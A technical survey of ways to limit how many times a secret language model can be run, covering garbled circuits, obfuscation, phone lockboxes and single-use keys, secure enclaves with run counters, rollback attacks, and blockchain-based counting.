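Most of the gates in this example multiply and add numbers one bit at a time. *Garbled Neural Networks are Practical* (Ball, Carmer and colleagues, 2019) instead uses arithmetic garbling, in which each wire carries a number modulo a small prime p. Each label is now a list of numbers modulo p, and the label for x is L + xΔ, where L is the label for 0.

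Bob can add two wires by adding their labels. He can also multiply a wire by a number he knows. Say p is 7 and he holds the label for 3, which is L + 3Δ. Doubling it gives 2L + 6Δ, which is the label for 6 on a new wire whose 0 label is 2L. Neither operation needs any data in the file. The circuit represents larger numbers by their remainders modulo several primes. For example, the remainders modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7 identify any number from 0 to 209.

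This suits the linear layers of a neural network, which only multiply by weights and add. Ball and colleagues built a tool that garbles a network from its description in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. They found their approach was up to 100 times more efficient than garbling the same kind of network bit by bit.

Other layers still take a lot of work to garble. A common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the circuit has to find each number's sign. This means combining all of the number's remainders using garbled tables, whereas in binary a single bit gives the sign. The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind language models, add another difficulty. They multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the user's input, so Bob cannot treat either one as a known constant.

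For a one-time program, even the linear layers may require ciphertexts. Bob can multiply a label by a weight only if he knows the weight, and the owner usually wants to hide the weights. The owner could instead garble a table that gives the label for w·x for each possible x, which takes p − 1 ciphertexts for each prime p. A 30-bit sum needs the ten primes up to 29, so each secret multiplication takes 119 ciphertexts, or about 1.9 kilobytes. For the example model, this comes to 13 terabytes per token. A better encoding might reduce that, but results for networks with public weights are a poor guide to how much data is needed to protect secret ones.

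### Measurements on real networks

The networks that researchers have garbled and measured are much smaller than a language model. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* reports on a two-layer network. The first layer took 1.84 MiB of data, and both layers together took 3.54 MiB (one MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). All of this data had to be sent again for every run.

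The same network under homomorphic encryption needed about 150 MiB to set up and then about 1 MiB per run. At these rates, garbling uses less data for the first 59 runs and more after that. Setup took about 4.8 seconds, and each layer then added about 0.02 seconds.

*CryptoNite* (2021) reports the storage needed to run ResNet-32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Preparing to classify one image took 5.3 gigabytes on the user's device, mostly for the garbled circuit, so a device with 8 gigabytes set aside could hold the data for only one image at a time.

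Those 5.3 gigabytes cover only the activation functions, because the protocol uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers. *Tabula* (2022) reports that garbling one ReLU on a 32-bit number takes 2 kilobytes, the size of 64 AND gates garbled with half gates. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 multiply-accumulates before its ReLU, and garbling those bit by bit at 8-bit precision would take 4.8 megabytes. A fully garbled network could therefore be far larger than the figures for mixed protocols.

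*Tabula* replaces the garbled ReLU with an interactive method that uses 16 bytes of communication, whatever the precision. This reduces a network's total communication more than twentyfold compared with 32-bit garbled circuits. Garbled circuits need less communication at lower precision, so the reduction is only eight- or ninefold when both methods use as few bits as they can while staying within 1–2% of the original accuracy.

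Work on transformers has largely moved to other techniques. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites several homomorphic encryption systems, as well as protocols in which several parties compute together. The title of one paper it cites, on a system called PermLLM, claims private inference for large language models "within 3 seconds" over a wide-area network. *EncFormer* (2026) cites a paper on another system, PUMA, whose title gives a time of five minutes for LLaMA-7B, which is about the size of the model in the example above.

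These times are impressive compared with a 34-terabyte download, but they apply to protocols that need other computers to take part in every run, while a one-time program has to be delivered complete. *Dash* (2023) comes closer because it garbles an entire image-recognition network arithmetically, and the parties exchange no messages for the hidden layers. A one-time program built this way would still need one-time memories for the input labels and a way to keep the weights secret.

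An owner who ships a program cannot simply use homomorphic encryption for its expensive layers. Bob could run the model on encrypted weights, but the key that decrypts the answer would also decrypt the weights. If the owner keeps the key, Bob needs the owner to decrypt every answer.

### How far obfuscation has come

Obfuscation would avoid much of this, because a single obfuscated model could be used for all k runs instead of a new garbled copy for each, as long as some other component enforced the limit.

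*Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes an early attempt at obfuscation, using a 16-bit point function. This function checks whether its input equals one secret value and consists of just 16 OR gates. On a rented machine with 32 processor cores, obfuscating it took about 7 hours and running the result once took about 3 hours. The obfuscated program took up 31 gigabytes. It had only 52 bits of security, meaning that an attacker would need about 2^52 steps to break it, which is within reach of ordinary computers.

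More recent work uses different mathematics. Suegami's team at the Ethereum Foundation, Machina iO, is trying to make indistinguishability obfuscation usable. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge podcast newsletter about the team's work, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function with 4 input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone who can run it without limit can record the output for every input.

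Even that test left out much of the scheme. In slides from July 2025, Suegami and colleagues listed what was missing from their code:

- Its homomorphic evaluation handled only linear operations.
- It encrypted a fixed key rather than the whole circuit.
- It lacked the hashing step that turns the simpler form of obfuscation they had built into the full one.
- They could not prove the security of one component, a pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random).
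- The chosen parameters might have been too optimistic about security.

Suegami and colleagues had fully implemented their new method for feeding the input bits into the obfuscated program. Earlier schemes build obfuscation from functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Running the obfuscated program then requires repeating a slow encryption step for every input bit. Diamond iO replaces this step with matrix multiplications. In the June 2026 revision of their abstract, Suegami and colleagues estimate that feeding in the input bits is now at least 2^118 times faster.

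That improvement does not make obfuscation practical, because decryption in the functional encryption scheme still takes most of the running time. The paper estimates that the part it improved now takes less than 10^-31 percent of the total. If that part took even one machine operation, the whole computation would take more than 10^33 operations, or over 30 million years on a computer that does 10^18 operations per second.

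The scheme's security also depends on newer assumptions than the usual ones in lattice cryptography. One of them, all-product LWE, was introduced for Diamond iO. Another is evasive LWE, some forms of which have already been attacked, though Suegami and colleagues believe they can avoid those attacks.

The 2026 roadmap in *Machina iO*, a project housed in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group, scheduled obfuscation of programs with inputs of at least 64 bits for the third quarter. It described this as the first practical obfuscation "beyond lookup-table scale" and listed the roadmap as 10% complete. Meeting that target would be real progress, but 64 bits is only four tokens at 16 bits each, and the target doesn't include running a large network on them.

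### Obfuscating a whole model

Theory has advanced much further than the code. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) includes a short survey of obfuscation, which credits Jain, Lin and Sahai with a scheme for all polynomial-size circuits based on well-founded assumptions. But polynomial overhead can still be very large. According to the survey, a standard first step in some older schemes turns a formula of size s into a program of length s^3.64. A formula with 1,000 gates would become a program of about 80 billion steps, before any encryption.

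Long inputs are a separate problem. General security proofs lose a factor that grows exponentially with the input length, so a 16,000-bit prompt would require very long keys, much as in the revised 2008 proof for one-time programs. Later schemes avoid this loss when there is a short proof that the two programs being compared always give the same answers. In one of these schemes, the obfuscated program's size and running time are also nearly proportional to the sizes of the circuit and that proof.

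According to the survey, a 2025 result by Jain, Jin and colleagues makes the size of an obfuscated program depend only on the secret part of its description. This suits neural networks fairly well, since the owner can often publish the architecture and keep only the weights secret. But in the example the weights alone are 7 gigabytes, and even a small obfuscated program can be very slow to run.

The owner may not need to obfuscate the model itself. A well-known approach combines homomorphic encryption with a small obfuscated program:

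1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to Bob, along with an obfuscated program that contains the decryption key.
2. Bob runs the model on the encrypted weights and gets an encrypted answer. He also produces a short proof that he did the computation correctly.
3. The obfuscated program checks the proof and decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid.

The obfuscated program can be much smaller than the model, because it only has to verify Bob's proof and decrypt the answer. If it didn't check the proof, Bob could give it the encrypted weights instead of an answer and have it decrypt them. Bob still has to produce the proof and run the whole model under homomorphic encryption, which is much slower than running it normally.

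Suegami and colleagues list five steps toward practical obfuscation, the last of which is to put decryption and proof checking inside an obfuscated circuit. PSE's roadmap scheduled the proof-checking work to start in the last quarter of 2026. Even this small program would have to read an encrypted answer and a proof, which together are far longer than 64 bits. For now, a construction that relies on general-purpose obfuscation can show that a k-time language model is possible in principle, but nobody could build one that way.

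## Making one-time memories from phones and ordinary processors

The phone component that protects the passcode could replace the one-time memory of Goldwasser and colleagues. It erases a secret after too many wrong guesses, though it cannot offer a choice between two secrets. With several thousand of these components, an owner can build a one-time program for a short input.

### The counter lockbox

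Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, in *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (2022), call this component a counter lockbox, a term they took from Apple. It works like this:

1. The owner chooses a password and a maximum number of wrong guesses. The lockbox creates a random key and gives the owner a copy.
2. Anyone who later enters the right password receives the key.
3. Each wrong guess adds one to a tamper-resistant counter. When the counter reaches the maximum, the lockbox erases the key.

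Apple has built counter lockboxes into its phones and tablets since autumn 2020. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Signal similarly protect their users' backups with secure hardware in data centres. Apple's and Signal's services allow ten guesses. None of these systems lets customers load their own programs into the secure hardware, so Eldridge and colleagues could use only the password check.

A lockbox is weaker than a one-time memory because it holds only one secret. Suppose the owner puts the 0 label for an input wire in a lockbox with password 0, and the 1 label in a lockbox with password 1. Each lockbox allows a single guess, and the owner shuffles them so that Bob can't tell which is which. If Bob wants the 0 label, he is supposed to enter 0 in both, which opens one and makes the other erase its key.

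Bob can cheat by entering 0 in one lockbox and checking whether it opens before he tries the other. If it opens, which happens half the time, he knows the other one has password 1, so he opens that too and gets both labels. If the lockbox erases its key instead, he enters 0 in the other and still gets the label he wanted, so he loses nothing by trying.

The owner can make cheating harder by spreading each label over several lockboxes. Suppose each wire has four, two with password 0 and two with password 1, in random order. The owner XORs the 0 label with the keys from both 0 lockboxes and publishes the result, then does the same with the 1 label and the 1 lockboxes. An honest Bob enters his bit in all four and gets the two keys he needs. To get both labels, he needs all four keys, so he must guess every password correctly. The six possible orders are equally likely, so his chance is 1 in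 6.

With ℓ lockboxes for each label, his chance is (ℓ!)²/(2ℓ)!, which is 1 in 70 for eight lockboxes across both labels and 1 in 3,432 for fourteen. But Bob can try this on every wire, and one success is enough to break an ordinary garbled circuit. Eldridge and colleagues aim to keep his overall chance below about 1 in 2^50, or one in a quadrillion. For a 256-bit input, this simple method then needs 62 lockboxes per bit, or 15,872 in total.

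### Making a few failures harmless

Eldridge and colleagues reduce the total number of lockboxes by using fewer per wire and accepting that Bob may get both labels on a few wires. To make this harmless, they require him to encode his input with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that any two valid inputs differ in many places.

A simple code writes each bit three times, so the only valid inputs are 000 and 111. Suppose Bob enters 000 but also extracts the 1 labels for the first two wires. He can form 000, 010, 100 and 110, but only 000 is valid. To switch to 111, he would also need the 1 label for the third wire.

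The program must therefore withhold its real input labels from anyone whose input is not valid. The owner ensures this with a small extra garbling that releases a secret z only if Bob's input x satisfies a public set of linear equations, Mx = u. The arithmetic is on single bits, so addition is XOR.

1. The owner draws a random string r_i for each wire i, and one secret random matrix s.
2. The 0 label for wire i is r_i. The 1 label is r_i XOR s·M_i, where M_i is column i of M.
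3. The owner publishes z XOR s·u XOR all the strings r_i.

Bob XORs the published string with the labels he holds. The strings r_i cancel, which leaves z XOR s·(u XOR Mx). If Mx equals u, the last term is zero and he gets z. Otherwise a random string still masks z. In the full construction, z is one input label of the main garbled circuit, and the equations Mx = u check that Bob's input is valid and that the relevant bit matches that label. This extra garbling is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

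For a 256-bit input, the code Eldridge and colleagues chose produces 752 bits, with 14 lockboxes for each bit. Bob needs both labels on at least 17 of the 752 wires to switch to another valid input, but on average he would get both on about 0.2 wires.

The table compares their totals with what the simple method would need for the same level of security:

| Length of input | Simple method | With an error-correcting code |
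|---|---|---|
| 192 bits | 11,904 | 7,224 |
| 256 bits | 15,872 | 10,528 |
| 560 bits | 35,840 | 18,228 |
| 5,000 bits | 330,000 | 113,440 |
| 300,000 bits | 21.6 million | 5.9 million |

The main theorem covers every program, and its only cryptographic assumption is that one-way functions exist. The number of lockboxes per input bit stays below a fixed constant, however long the input is. Bob may cheat in any way, but the theorem assumes the owner builds the program honestly. It also assumes the password check is the only way into a lockbox, so it offers no protection if Bob can read the chip's memory or reset its counter.

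Eldridge and colleagues also show how to make the number of lockboxes independent of the input's length. Bob first compresses his input to a short hash and uses the lockboxes only for the hash. With a 256-bit hash, 10,528 lockboxes are enough for any input. However, the owner then has to garble slow public-key operations for every bit of the original input, and the security proof needs stronger assumptions. The researchers consider this version mainly theoretical for now.

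If the lockboxes allow ten guesses instead of one, the owner can use up nine guesses before delivery. Alternatively, the owner can pick each password at random from ten strings that end in 0, or from ten that end in 1. An honest Bob tries all ten strings that end in his bit. A cheating Bob has ten guesses at twenty possible passwords, so he is no better off than with one guess at two passwords.

### Where to get ten thousand lockboxes

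Early tests by Eldridge and colleagues suggested that an Apple device can hold up to 1,024 lockboxes at once. An iPad Air cost about $300 in 2022, or roughly 30 cents per lockbox. A single run on a 256-bit input would take 11 iPads, costing about $3,300. For a 1,000-token prompt, which is 16,000 bits long, the error-correcting version would take more than 300 iPads per run. Ordinary apps cannot use these lockboxes, so the owner would have to jailbreak every device (remove Apple's software restrictions).

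Cloud lockboxes cost less but are harder to collect. Apple and Google provide one per account, and anyone opening thousands of accounts would have to get around the companies' anti-spam measures. Signal requires a phone number for each one, and a number costs about 50 cents a month. Bob would also need to be online to use the lockboxes, although he would contact the lockbox provider rather than the program's owner.

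For now, this limits the method to short inputs. Eldridge and colleagues suggest using it for programs that sign a payment to one 160-bit Bitcoin address, or that check a password or a simplified biometric measurement. According to PortSwigger's news report on the work, *Authentication idea advanced but not yet fulfilled*, one researcher considered preventing brute-force attacks the clearest application.

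### Keys that work only once

Some Android phones have a feature much closer to a one-time memory. According to Android's developer documentation, an app can create a cryptographic key with a maximum number of uses. The phone reduces a counter each time the key decrypts or signs something, and deletes the key when the counter reaches zero.

A key that decrypts only once could release just one of a wire's two labels. The owner encrypts the labels separately under the same single-use key. Bob decrypts the one he wants, and the phone then deletes the key, so he can never decrypt the other. Vandana Gunupudi and Stephen Tate had proposed count-limited keys for this kind of choice before the 2008 paper appeared, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this earlier method required a change to the security chips in PCs.

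Android's documentation does not discuss wire labels, so this is an untested idea. To make it work, the owner would have to deal with several problems:

- **One use has to mean one label.** Some encryption modes accept messages of any length, so Bob could join the two ciphertexts and decrypt both in a single operation. The owner needs a mode that rules this out, such as RSA with OAEP padding, which handles one short message at a time.
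- **The secure hardware has to do the counting.** On some phones it can't, and Android's ordinary software enforces the limit instead. Tests in a copy of Android's source code hosted by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, show what happens then. After the last permitted use, the secure hardware still accepts another operation. A Bob who has taken control of the phone's software could keep using the key.
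- **The owner has to know which kind of phone Bob has.** Wu (2021), in *Limited use key*, added a way for apps to find out whether the hardware can enforce a limit of one use, any number of uses, or none. A remote owner shouldn't simply believe an app on Bob's phone, but the limit also appears in the key's attestation, a signed record of its properties that includes whether hardware or software enforces them.

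According to comments in the same source code, the developers did not expect any secure hardware to enforce limits above one, because it has too little protected storage. A one-time memory only needs a limit of one. Under another test in the e Foundation's copy, hardware that can resist rollback (the restoring of deleted keys from old copies) must itself enforce single-use keys.

A 256-bit input would need 256 of these single-use keys instead of 10,528 lockboxes. The owner could encrypt the labels for Bob's own phone without shipping him any hardware. A 1,000-token prompt would still need 16,000 keys, and the shortage of protected storage that rules out higher limits might also prevent a phone from holding that many at once.

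### What it takes to evaluate the garbled circuit

Lockboxes and single-use keys only replace the one-time memories. Bob still has to evaluate the garbled circuit. Järvinen, Kolesnikov and colleagues measured how long this takes on dedicated hardware in *Garbled Circuits for Leakage-Resilience* (2010), but they did not build the one-time memories. They studied one-time programs as a defence against side channels, since someone who watches every step of a garbled evaluation still learns only the result.

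Their test program was AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 128 bits at a time. They reduced its circuit to 7,200 gates that need encrypted tables, which made a 338-kilobyte file. A custom design on a reprogrammable chip evaluated the circuit in 0.144 seconds. A second design, in which a small processor did most of the computation, took 1.25 seconds.

An ordinary AES circuit on the same chip takes about 0.15 microseconds, so the garbled version was about 950,000 times slower. One conventional defence against power measurements slows AES by a factor of only about four, but it has not been proven to stop every leak. Järvinen and colleagues thought that garbling might still be worthwhile where security matters most.

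At about 20 microseconds per gate, the chip would take about eight months to process the trillion gates needed to generate one token from a 7-billion-weight model. Current hardware should be far faster, because the chip ran at 50 MHz and spent most of its time reading and writing memory. Even so, garbling adds a lot of work, as the comparison with ordinary AES shows.

Järvinen and colleagues also shrank the one-time memories for programs with long outputs. Each memory stores a share of one short random string instead of a mask as long as the output, and Bob needs the whole string to read any of the output. The security proof is in the random-oracle model.

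### Letting an ordinary processor enforce the limit

Zhao and colleagues used two security features of an ordinary PC instead of thousands of components. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) suspends everything else on the computer and runs one protected program. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip with storage that only recognised software can access. It stores a flag that records whether the program has run. Bob can copy the hard disk, but he can't restore an old value of the flag. The program sets the flag as soon as it starts, so Bob loses his run if the computer crashes halfway.

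They built two versions. In the direct version, the protected program does the whole computation and gives Bob the result. In the garbled version, it only checks the flag and releases one label for each bit of Bob's input. Bob then restarts the machine normally and evaluates the garbled circuit, though he could also evaluate it on another computer.

The test application was a genetic test for breast cancer risk. A company's secret data lists variants of the BRCA1 gene and how much each adds to the risk, 880 bits in all. The customer's input is a file of 701,478 genetic variants, or about 22.4 million bits. The customer doesn't want to send this file to anyone, and the company doesn't want the customer to learn how the test works and use it on other people.

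| | Direct version | Garbled version |
|---|---|---|
| Company's preparation | 5.6 seconds | About 8 minutes |
| Customer's run | 33 seconds | About 57 minutes |

The garbled version was about 100 times slower for the customer, even though Zhao and colleagues evaluated it on a 40-core server because their test PC had too little memory.

The garbled version did better when the company had more data and the customer had less. With 88,000 bits from the company and 224,000 from the customer, the customer's part took about 35 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for the direct version. Zhao and colleagues concluded that garbling is better when the owner's data is large and the user's input is small, and the direct version is better otherwise.

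That advantage depends heavily on how they protected the company's data. The direct version used the TPM to decrypt each small record separately. Doing so limits how much an attacker could steal by removing the memory modules during a run, but each TPM operation takes about half a second. Zhao and colleagues note that the direct version could instead encrypt all the data under one master key, so that the TPM only has to protect that key. The garbled version already does this with its labels. With the same change, the direct version would probably be faster in most cases, because ordinary code runs much faster than a garbled circuit.

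The result does not carry over to language models, even though they also combine a large secret, the weights, with a small input, the prompt. The garbled version's running time hardly changed when the company's data grew a hundredfold, but a neural network computes with all its weights, so its garbled circuit grows with them.

The system protects the owner's data but does not try to hide the program. Zhao and colleagues assume that Bob might tap connections on the motherboard or clone the disk, but not examine the inside of a chip or replace one. Both sides must trust Intel and the maker of the TPM. A suitable computer cost about $500 in 2018, which is a lot for one run, though the method can support more than one run per device.

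One of their examples is a program that plays the board game Go, whose artificial intelligence is the owner's secret. Bob can replay a game with exactly the same moves, but the program stops if he changes one, so he can't go back and see how it responds to a better move.

### Malware that needs no operator

Eldridge and colleagues warn that criminals could use one-time programs too. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Its operator usually must stay in contact with the victim to release the key, which gives investigators a chance to trace the operator or shut down the server. A one-time program could hold the key and release it on proof of payment, so the malware would not need to contact its operator.

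Other researchers had already described such autonomous ransomware. Eldridge and colleagues add that even simple password lockboxes can provide the hidden computation it needs, if an app can create enough of them. They present their totals as a guide to how many lockboxes a phone or cloud service can safely offer. A limit low enough to prevent this misuse would also stop an honest owner from building a one-time program from them.

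## Secure processors that run the model and keep the count

The owner can avoid garbling by sending Bob an encrypted model that only a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on his machine can decrypt. Code inside the enclave runs the model, counts the runs and stops after k of them. In most of the recent tests, this slowed language models by 1% to 18%, whereas a garbled model with 7 billion weights would need tens of terabytes for each token. The weak points are the count, which the enclave has to store somewhere while the power is off, and the chip itself, which is in Bob's possession.

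### From attestation to the last run

An owner who sends secrets to a distant machine needs evidence that a real enclave will receive them. Attestation provides it, in the form of a report that the processor signs with a key its manufacturer vouches for. With k = 100, the process goes like this:

1. The owner writes the enclave program, which contains the code for running the model and the limit of 100, but not the weights. Bob may read it.
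2. Bob loads the program into an enclave. The enclave generates a pair of keys, keeps the secret key and gives out the public one.
3. The processor signs a report containing the public key and a fingerprint of the program. Bob forwards it to the owner.
4. The owner checks the signature and the fingerprint, encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them. If Bob has already downloaded the encrypted weights, the owner only needs to send the key that unlocks them.
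5. For each query, the enclave checks the count, adds one, stores the new count, runs the model and releases the answer. After 100 runs it returns an error.

If Bob changes the limit to a million, the fingerprint changes and the owner won't send the weights. If he runs the program outside an enclave, he can't produce a valid signature. After step 4, the owner has nothing more to do.

### MLCapsule

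*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) is an early design for companies that sell predictions by the query. It is meant to let customers run a model offline on their own computers without getting unlimited use of it. The owner sets a limit when it supplies the weights, and the enclave checks its counter against that limit before every prediction.

This works like a prepaid card, and the customer must contact the owner to buy more queries. Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a version that allows billing per query. The customer sends the owner a hash of each query (a short fingerprint that conceals most of its content), and the enclave answers only after receiving the owner's signature on that hash.

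MLCapsule keeps the weights secret but treats the network's architecture as public. Hanzlik and colleagues prove that a customer learns no more about the weights than they could by querying the same model on a server. The simulator in their proof may query the model as often as the attacker does, so the proof does not show that the cap holds. The customer's data never leaves the machine, and customers can confirm this by inspecting the enclave's code.

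The researchers built a prototype with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which creates enclaves for individual programs. They tested it on two image classifiers:

| Network | Ordinary run | Run in the enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 736 ms | 1,145 ms | 1.55 times |
| MobileNet | 197 ms | 427 ms | 2.16 times |

Memory caused much of the difficulty, because an enclave could use only about 90 megabytes. A single layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights takes up 64 megabytes, and the enclave also needed room for the encrypted copy. The layer took about a second to run until the researchers decrypted it in 2-megabyte pieces, which cut the time to 0.097 seconds. A language model with 7 billion one-byte weights takes up nearly 80 times as much memory as the enclave could use.

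Intel has deprecated SGX on end-user devices, according to *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025). Hanzlik and colleagues had expected every PC with an Intel processor to support it eventually. The 2025 paper studies a possible successor for phones and other small devices, a design from the chip company Arm that protects a whole virtual machine and allows much more memory than SGX. The paper suggests building a maximum number of inferences into the protected software but doesn't test such a limit.

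Abdollahi and colleagues used a simulator because no chip with Arm's design existed when they wrote. Models including GPT-2 and a chat model with 1.1 billion weights needed 17% to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. The simulator can't reliably predict running times, and the researchers call their figures preliminary.

### The slowdown on current hardware

Server processors no longer have the 90-megabyte limit on enclave memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on Intel servers in SGX enclaves and under Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine. Throughput fell by less than 10% in most tests, and each token took up to 20% longer.

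The largest model, with 70 billion weights, didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor. Spreading a model over two processors raised TDX's overhead to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%. SGX's overhead came mainly from poor software support for placing data near the processor that uses it.

Fast inference usually requires graphics chips (GPUs), and recent Nvidia GPUs can join the enclave. The main processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other, and the GPU supplies its own attestation report. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses of 15.0% and 17.5% for two models. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential throughput instead of the ordinary throughput.

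Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, report the lowest figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They tested Nvidia's newer B200 chips with a model of 229 billion weights.

| Hardware | Model | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server with SGX | Llama 2 | About 5–6% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel server with TDX | Llama 2 | About 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
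| One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

These results depend heavily on the software. With standard settings, Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30–40% on some workloads. The GPU calculates as fast as usual, but each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, a step took 2.4 times as long as without encryption. When the researchers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one batch, the step took 1.04 times as long.

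*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the losses to the link between the processor and the GPU. Serving software normally saves time by copying data while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode these copies must run one at a time, so a default setting that usually saves about 3 milliseconds per step adds about 4 milliseconds instead.

Loading a model also takes longer, because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link. When Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100 for *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode. An enclave that enforces a run limit should therefore keep the model loaded between runs if it can. Attestation needn't slow inference, since it can happen beforehand. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation system added no overhead to running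 Llama 3.1 8B in an already protected virtual machine.

Chrapek, Wang, Asad, and their co-workers did not test a run limit. But updating the run count once per answer should add little to the time needed to generate hundreds of tokens, even on a slow security chip like the one Zhao and colleagues used.

Their work also mostly considers customers who rent a cloud machine and want to protect their data from the company that runs it. The threat is different for a k-time program, whose owner needs protection from the person who controls the machine and may have it in his own building for years.

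### Restoring an old count

An enclave's working memory doesn't survive a restart, so the enclave has to save its count on Bob's disk. Before it does so, it seals the file, meaning that it encrypts the contents with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive. Bob can't read or edit the file, but he can copy it:

1. After setup, the sealed file contains the weights and a count of 0. Bob makes a copy.
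2. He uses all 100 runs. The file now contains a count of 100, and the enclave refuses to continue.
3. He restarts the enclave and gives it the copy from step 1.

The old file passes every check, because the enclave wrote it. Nothing in the file shows that a newer one exists, and the enclave has no other record to compare it with, so Bob gets another 100 runs. This form of reset attack is called a rollback. Bob could also start two enclaves from the same file, and each would count to 100 separately.

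Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX is open to rollback and cite other researchers' methods for preventing it. MLCapsule's cap depends on adding one of those methods. Four years later, *TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of problems with running models on small devices, proposed similar prepaid packages and still described secure offline counting on untrusted hardware as difficult.

The enclave can keep both the weights and the count only in its working memory, so that a restart erases both and leaves no old file to restore. But Bob then loses his remaining runs whenever the power fails, unless the owner is available to set up the enclave again and knows how many runs Bob has used.

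### Counters in hardware and on other machines

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that software can raise but not lower. It can serve as the count for a plain limit on runs. If the counter stands at 500 when the owner sends the weights, the enclave saves 500 as its starting point, raises the counter by one before each answer, and stops at 600. If Bob then restores an old file, he gets back the same starting point, and the counter still stands at 600. As with a one-time memory, the update has to come before the output.

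When the program is a language model holding a conversation, the enclave has to recognise the latest version of the conversation as well as keep a count. *Giving State to the Stateless*, by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, describes an earlier system called Memoir that keeps a checkpoint of the program's state in the chip's own protected storage, so that the enclave can reject an outdated file.

Protected storage makes a chip more expensive, and Kaptchuk and colleagues cite several cases in which attackers bypassed it with fairly cheap physical or electronic methods. The flag that Zhao and colleagues kept in a PC's security chip relies on the same kind of storage.

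Another earlier system, ROTE, spreads the record across enclaves on different machines. Bob's enclave sends each new count to the others and retrieves the latest one from them after a restart. Bob can't reset the count by restoring an old copy of his own disk, because the other machines still have the higher number. If he controls all of them, though, he can roll them back too.

Kaptchuk and colleagues object that relying on a trusted server or a small group of servers only moves the problem, since someone could attack those machines in the same way. Someone also has to keep the servers running, and many connected devices outlive the company that made them.

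### Counting on a public ledger

In 2019, Kaptchuk and colleagues instead proposed using a public ledger, a record, such as a blockchain, that anyone can add to and nobody can change or erase. Anyone who posts to the ledger receives a proof of publication that the enclave can check.

If the count is posted on the ledger and the enclave reads it before each run, Bob can get around the limit by showing the enclave an old copy of the ledger, with a genuine proof, from when the count was lower. The enclave cannot tell that the copy is old because it reaches the ledger only through Bob's computer and has no clock it can trust.

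Kaptchuk and colleagues solve this by making Bob commit to his input before the enclave runs:

1. Bob posts a commitment to his next input, tagged with the enclave's identifier. The commitment hides the input, but Bob can't later claim that it stands for a different one.
2. He gives the enclave the input, a copy of the ledger with its proof, and the latest saved state. The enclave encrypted that state earlier, and it includes a step number.
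3. The enclave checks that the number of tagged posts matches the step number and that the latest post matches the input.
4. It runs the program, raises the step number, encrypts the new state and gives Bob the result.

Suppose Bob has finished the fifth run and wants to repeat it with a different prompt. If he posts the new prompt, the ledger contains six tagged posts, which no longer match the saved state from before the fifth run. An old copy of the ledger does match, but its latest post commits him to the original prompt, so he can only make the enclave repeat the run with the input he already used.

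A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so Bob could repeat the same run to collect many answers to one prompt. To prevent this, the enclave computes its random numbers from a secret key and the inputs, which makes every repeat give exactly the same answer.

The enclave needs protected storage only for that one key. Several copies of the enclave on different machines can share a single count, which local counters can't do. The enclave doesn't have to read the whole ledger if each post points to the previous one and the ledger keeps a running hash of the chain.

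The limit depends on how hard it is to forge the ledger's proofs of publication. On blockchains such as Bitcoin, where participants compete to solve computational puzzles, forging a proof is expensive but possible. Bob might do it if the extra runs were worth more to him than the forgery cost.

Ledgers can also limit simpler programs without an enclave. *Single Use Delegatable Signatures Based on Smart Contracts* (2021) uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, to cap how many messages one person can sign on another's behalf. Each signature has to go through the contract. Alice could use this to let Bob sign at most 20 letters for her, without giving him special hardware.

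### One-time programs from a blockchain

In late 2017, Rishab Goyal and Vipul Goyal proposed one-time programs that need no trusted hardware. These programs keep the garbled circuit but replace the one-time memories with a blockchain.

Their method depends on witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a stated problem can open it. The owner locks both labels for each input wire. To open the 0 label, Bob needs a valid extension of the blockchain in which he has posted a 0 for that wire, followed by enough later blocks. He posts his input, waits for the blockchain to grow, and then uses it to unlock the matching labels. To run the program on a second input, he would need an alternative version of the blockchain with different input bits.

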